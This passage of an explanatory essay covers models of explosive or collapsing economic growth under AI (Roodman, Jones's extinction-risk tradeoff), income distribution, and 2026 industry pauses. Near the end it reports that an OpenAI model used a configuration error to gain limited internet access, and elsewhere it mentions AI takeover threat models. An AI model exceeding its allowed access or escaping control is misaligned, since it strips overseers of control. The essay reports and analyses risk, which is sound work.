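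New products create the opposite problem. A cure for a disease has no price before somebody invents it, so a price index cannot compare its price before and after. Official figures may therefore miss much of its value. De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods since 1800 shows how large such a correction might be and how much it depends on judgment.

It is also unclear whether AI systems would count as people. Under current rules, GDP includes the food workers buy, because it is consumption, but does not separately count the electricity a factory robot uses, because it is a business cost. Replacing workers with robots therefore changes measured output even if the factory makes the same things. Roodman suggests that future accounts might include the welfare of artificial minds, which would probably far outnumber people. Total output could then be enormous, while average income would depend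 almost entirely on which machines statisticians included.

Energy use is easier to measure, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a forecasting question about when the world's energy consumption will first be more than 30 percent higher than in any earlier year. Such a jump would be a good sign of an industrial explosion, but an economy could also become much richer through better medicine or software without using more energy.

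## Why the best and worst outcomes lie so far apart

Physical limits would make growth level off, but Roodman's models also allow output to crash. He concludes that an explosion is possible and that the world economy has no strong tendency to return to a steady path. He writes that output might "someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between." *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* plots five scenarios for output per person up to 2050, ranging from human extinction to an intelligence explosion. Roodman's equations support a spike much better than a plunge, and most of the case for a collapse comes from outside them.

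### Small differences at the start

In Roodman's Stone Age simulation, initial stocks of 0.03117 for technology, capital and human capital lead to an economic explosion around 1800, while stocks of 0.03107 lead to permanent poverty. In both cases, population falls at first, and after about 500 years the economy almost stops changing. The small difference in stocks then determines whether it grows or shrinks.

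In the single-variable equation with decay, the two paths separate slowly. The table uses an assumed scale effect of 0.5 and an assumed decay of 2 percent a year.

| Starting output, compared with the standstill | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 percent above | Infinite after 307 years |
| 1 percent above | Infinite after 531 years |
| 0.1 percent above | Infinite after 760 years |
| 1 percent below | Down to a quarter after 531 years, and still falling |

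After two centuries, the economy that started 1 percent above the standstill is 8 percent above it, and the one that started 1 percent below is 7 percent below. Someone living in either economy could hardly tell which way it was heading.

This sensitivity matters only near the standstill, though, and the modern economy is far above it. In Roodman's preferred fit, the standstill is at about $69 million a year, roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. Even if a catastrophe destroyed 90 percent of world output, the equation would still predict a recovery. With B at 0.55, growth would drop from the recent 3.65 percent to about 1 percent, and the predicted wait for infinite output would lengthen from 50 years to about 175.

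That is only slightly reassuring, because a single equation treats all output as alike. Roodman points out that when a model has several inputs, only a simulation can show whether given starting stocks of them lead to takeoff. A disaster that destroyed skills and knowledge might be harder to recover from than one that destroyed the same value of buildings.

### How much depends on chance

Chance can lead to very different outcomes from the same starting point. Roodman ran his preferred model 20 times, starting from output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. In one run output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion from that starting point is 1527. He imagines that in an early explosion someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, which led to further inventions.

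In these runs, luck affects when output takes off but almost never whether it does. The chance that it never takes off is 1.6 in 10 billion. In the version that Roodman fitted to a million years of annual and older data, that chance is 98 percent. Of 99 simulated histories, one took off and the rest dwindled.

Most of the contrast comes from where the records start. Roodman's estimates for the million-year version imply that output stands still at about $77 million a year. That record starts below this level, at $50 million, which is 125,000 people multiplied by $400. His preferred record starts at more than 20 times its own standstill level. The 98 percent figure therefore depends heavily on a guess, published in 1960, about how many people were alive a million years ago.

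Roodman suggests two possible explanations for the figure. Humanity may have been very lucky. Only a history that took off could contain anyone to study it, so our own takeoff is no evidence that takeoff was likely. Or the model may leave out too much. It has no mechanism like the one that kept population and food supply roughly in balance for most of history, and it uses the same parameters before and after the development of language. The second explanation is more convincing because the simulated histories look nothing like the actual record.

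In both versions, the chance of collapse from today's output is negligible. In the million-year version, the probability that an economy as large as that of 2019 never explodes is 5 × 10^−139. But Roodman inferred the size of the random shocks from a record in which the world economy never collapsed. The shocks in his equation also accumulate gradually, so the model cannot produce a sudden loss of most of the population.

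### An economy that uses up what it depends on

A physical ceiling would only stop growth. For output to collapse, growth has to destroy something that production needs. Roodman shows how this could happen by changing one assumption in the simulation that explodes around 1800. Natural resources, which he had held fixed, now follow the rule

change in resources per year = 0.001 × resources − 0.01 × output

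The stock of resources starts at 1 and regrows by 0.1 percent a year, much as plants regrow with sunlight. Each unit of output uses up a hundredth of a unit of resources. For most of the simulation, output is so small that resources slowly accumulate, and the explosion comes about a thousand years earlier as a result.

Resources begin to shrink once annual output exceeds a tenth of the remaining stock. At first this hardly affects output, because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in production. If the other inputs stayed the same, losing 90 percent of resources would lower output by just 21 percent. But the other inputs are exploding, so output keeps rising and uses up the remaining resources ever faster. Once the stock reaches zero, it cannot recover, because regrowth is proportional to what is left. Output also falls to zero, because the Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs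 together.

Output is a poor warning sign in this model because it peaks shortly before the collapse, when most of the damage has already happened.

Roodman gives safe water and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases as examples of resources that growth might exhaust. He considers his treatment of resources awkward and hopes the scenario is unrealistic. His main point is that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so predictions of infinite output are not a good reason to reject every model of this kind.

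The collapse depends on assuming that each unit of output always does the same damage. But people could switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water or store carbon. *The economic alignment problem* is pessimistic about relying on efficiency, because producers who need fewer resources per unit tend to make more units. It reports that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are proposed environmental safety limits. Crossing one of these limits is much less severe than driving an essential input to zero, and the simulation doesn't indicate how likely an input is to reach zero.

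### Disasters the equations leave out

Roodman thinks the most likely large shocks are human-made, because these can happen within decades, whereas most natural catastrophes of that size are rare on human timescales. He lists climate change, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war), an engineered pandemic and a collapse that AI sets off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds drone swarms and weapons nobody has thought of yet. It also describes AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own aims become able to overpower humanity.

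*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But 38 percent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 percent or higher. These are opinions, since there are no past extinctions of this kind from which to calculate a rate. Even a small risk would matter far more than anything in Roodman's equation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year adds up to about 5 percent over fifty years.

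Faster growth could itself raise the risk, because technology would speed up while people thought and learned at the same pace as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological progress happening ten times as fast. They compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

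They expect advice from AI to help but not to remove the problem, because people and institutions would still make many of the decisions. If they are right, AI that could do most research would make both an explosion in output and a catastrophe more likely, while weak AI would make both less likely.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent for each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1 percent risk that everyone dies. Society chooses when to stop, and consumption then stays constant. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

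value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth rate / annual risk of extinction

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. Because the left side is smaller, it makes sense to start. As people get richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption, so the left side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

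When that happens depends on θ, the parameter from the interest-rate formula that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then run AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

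If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is 5, and society should never start. The break-even risk is one-sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent a year in this example and 5 percent if growth were 30 percent. Jones stresses that he made up the risk figures. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2, so the model cannot show whether society should proceed.

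In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and a society that rejects AI continues to grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

| θ | AI raises growth to 10 percent | AI makes income infinite at once | Growth of 10 percent, and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

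When θ is 2, even infinite income is worth little because welfare has an upper limit. In Jones's units, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If income would otherwise stay at today's level forever, a jump from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, and after allowing for the wait, it provides half the gain. The jump therefore justifies a risk of only one in fourteen, or about 7 percent.

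Longer lives have no such limit. If AI halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people would gain years of life, the same thing extinction would take from them. Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect. With θ at 2 and infinite income, Jones finds that the added weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double.

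An acceptable extinction risk of 91 percent is a good reason to question how the model adds up welfare. It counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. The more reliable result is that if welfare has an upper limit, extra income alone justifies little risk, even when the extra income is infinite.

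Rich and poor people would also disagree about the gamble. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from higher income and should accept more risk. But extinction would affect everyone, so people could not each choose the level of risk that suited them.

### Who gets the output, and what it is for

Two worlds with the same output can differ greatly in how well people live. Suppose output rises a hundredfold while population stays the same. If everyone gets an equal share, each person has a hundred times today's average income. If 1 percent of people get 99 percent of the output, everyone else is left with about today's average.

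On Jones's measure of welfare, if everyone starts at 6 and θ is 1, sharing the gains from hundredfold growth equally raises the average to 10.6, while the unequal division raises it to only 6.1. If θ is 2, the averages are 6.99 and 6.02. In both cases, the unequal world gets only a small part of the benefit that equal sharing would bring.

Labor's share of income could fall toward zero under full automation, so the distribution of income would depend mostly on who owned the machines and on what governments taxed and paid out. *The economic alignment problem* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer. His prediction depends on politics as much as technology, because a government could tax capital and pay everyone an income. But people whose work nobody needs might find it harder to make their government do so.

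MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls the most advanced AI could seize power. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with machines would depend less on other people's cooperation, and such a regime might last a very long time. Its economic statistics could look excellent, because GWP counts weapons and surveillance equipment at their price, just as it counts medicines. The same growth in output could instead give everyone longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy.

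Average income can also rise after a disaster, as historians believe it did in Europe after the Black Death, when the survivors had more land each. So neither total output nor output per person is enough to tell a good future from a bad one.

### Whether people would change course

The fixed behavior in Roodman's model is an even greater weakness in the resource simulation, where people keep doing the same damage as their resources run out. Real people who saw water getting scarce would use less of it or find more. Roodman accepts this objection. He reads the simulations as evidence of a tendency to diverge, not as forecasts of utopia or ruin.

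World population stopped following von Foerster's curve because families chose to have fewer children, although they were not trying to prevent a singularity. People in Jones's model also change their behavior, becoming more cautious as they get richer, but this may happen too late. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on preventing them.

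In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

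OpenAI had to act on this that month, when it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but had not verified the company's fixes by late October.

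On 30 November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety rules in law because voluntary measures would not bind every company. In early December, six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

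These events show that companies will accept some delay even when no catastrophe has happened yet. But the delays lasted only weeks, and there is no public evidence of how much they reduced the risk. In Jones's first model, a pause that cut the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would be very valuable, because it would turn a technology not worth using into one worth using for years. Jones leaves out safety research and the option to wait. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds a possible pause to his model, and in its corrected results from August 2025, a pause is the best choice for some parameter values.

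The objection about human behavior weakens the case for a resource collapse more than for sudden disasters. Resources usually run down over years, and people can measure what is left. OpenAI's incident was also a useful warning, because the company was able to contain it and try again. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could switch off, might not give people a second chance.
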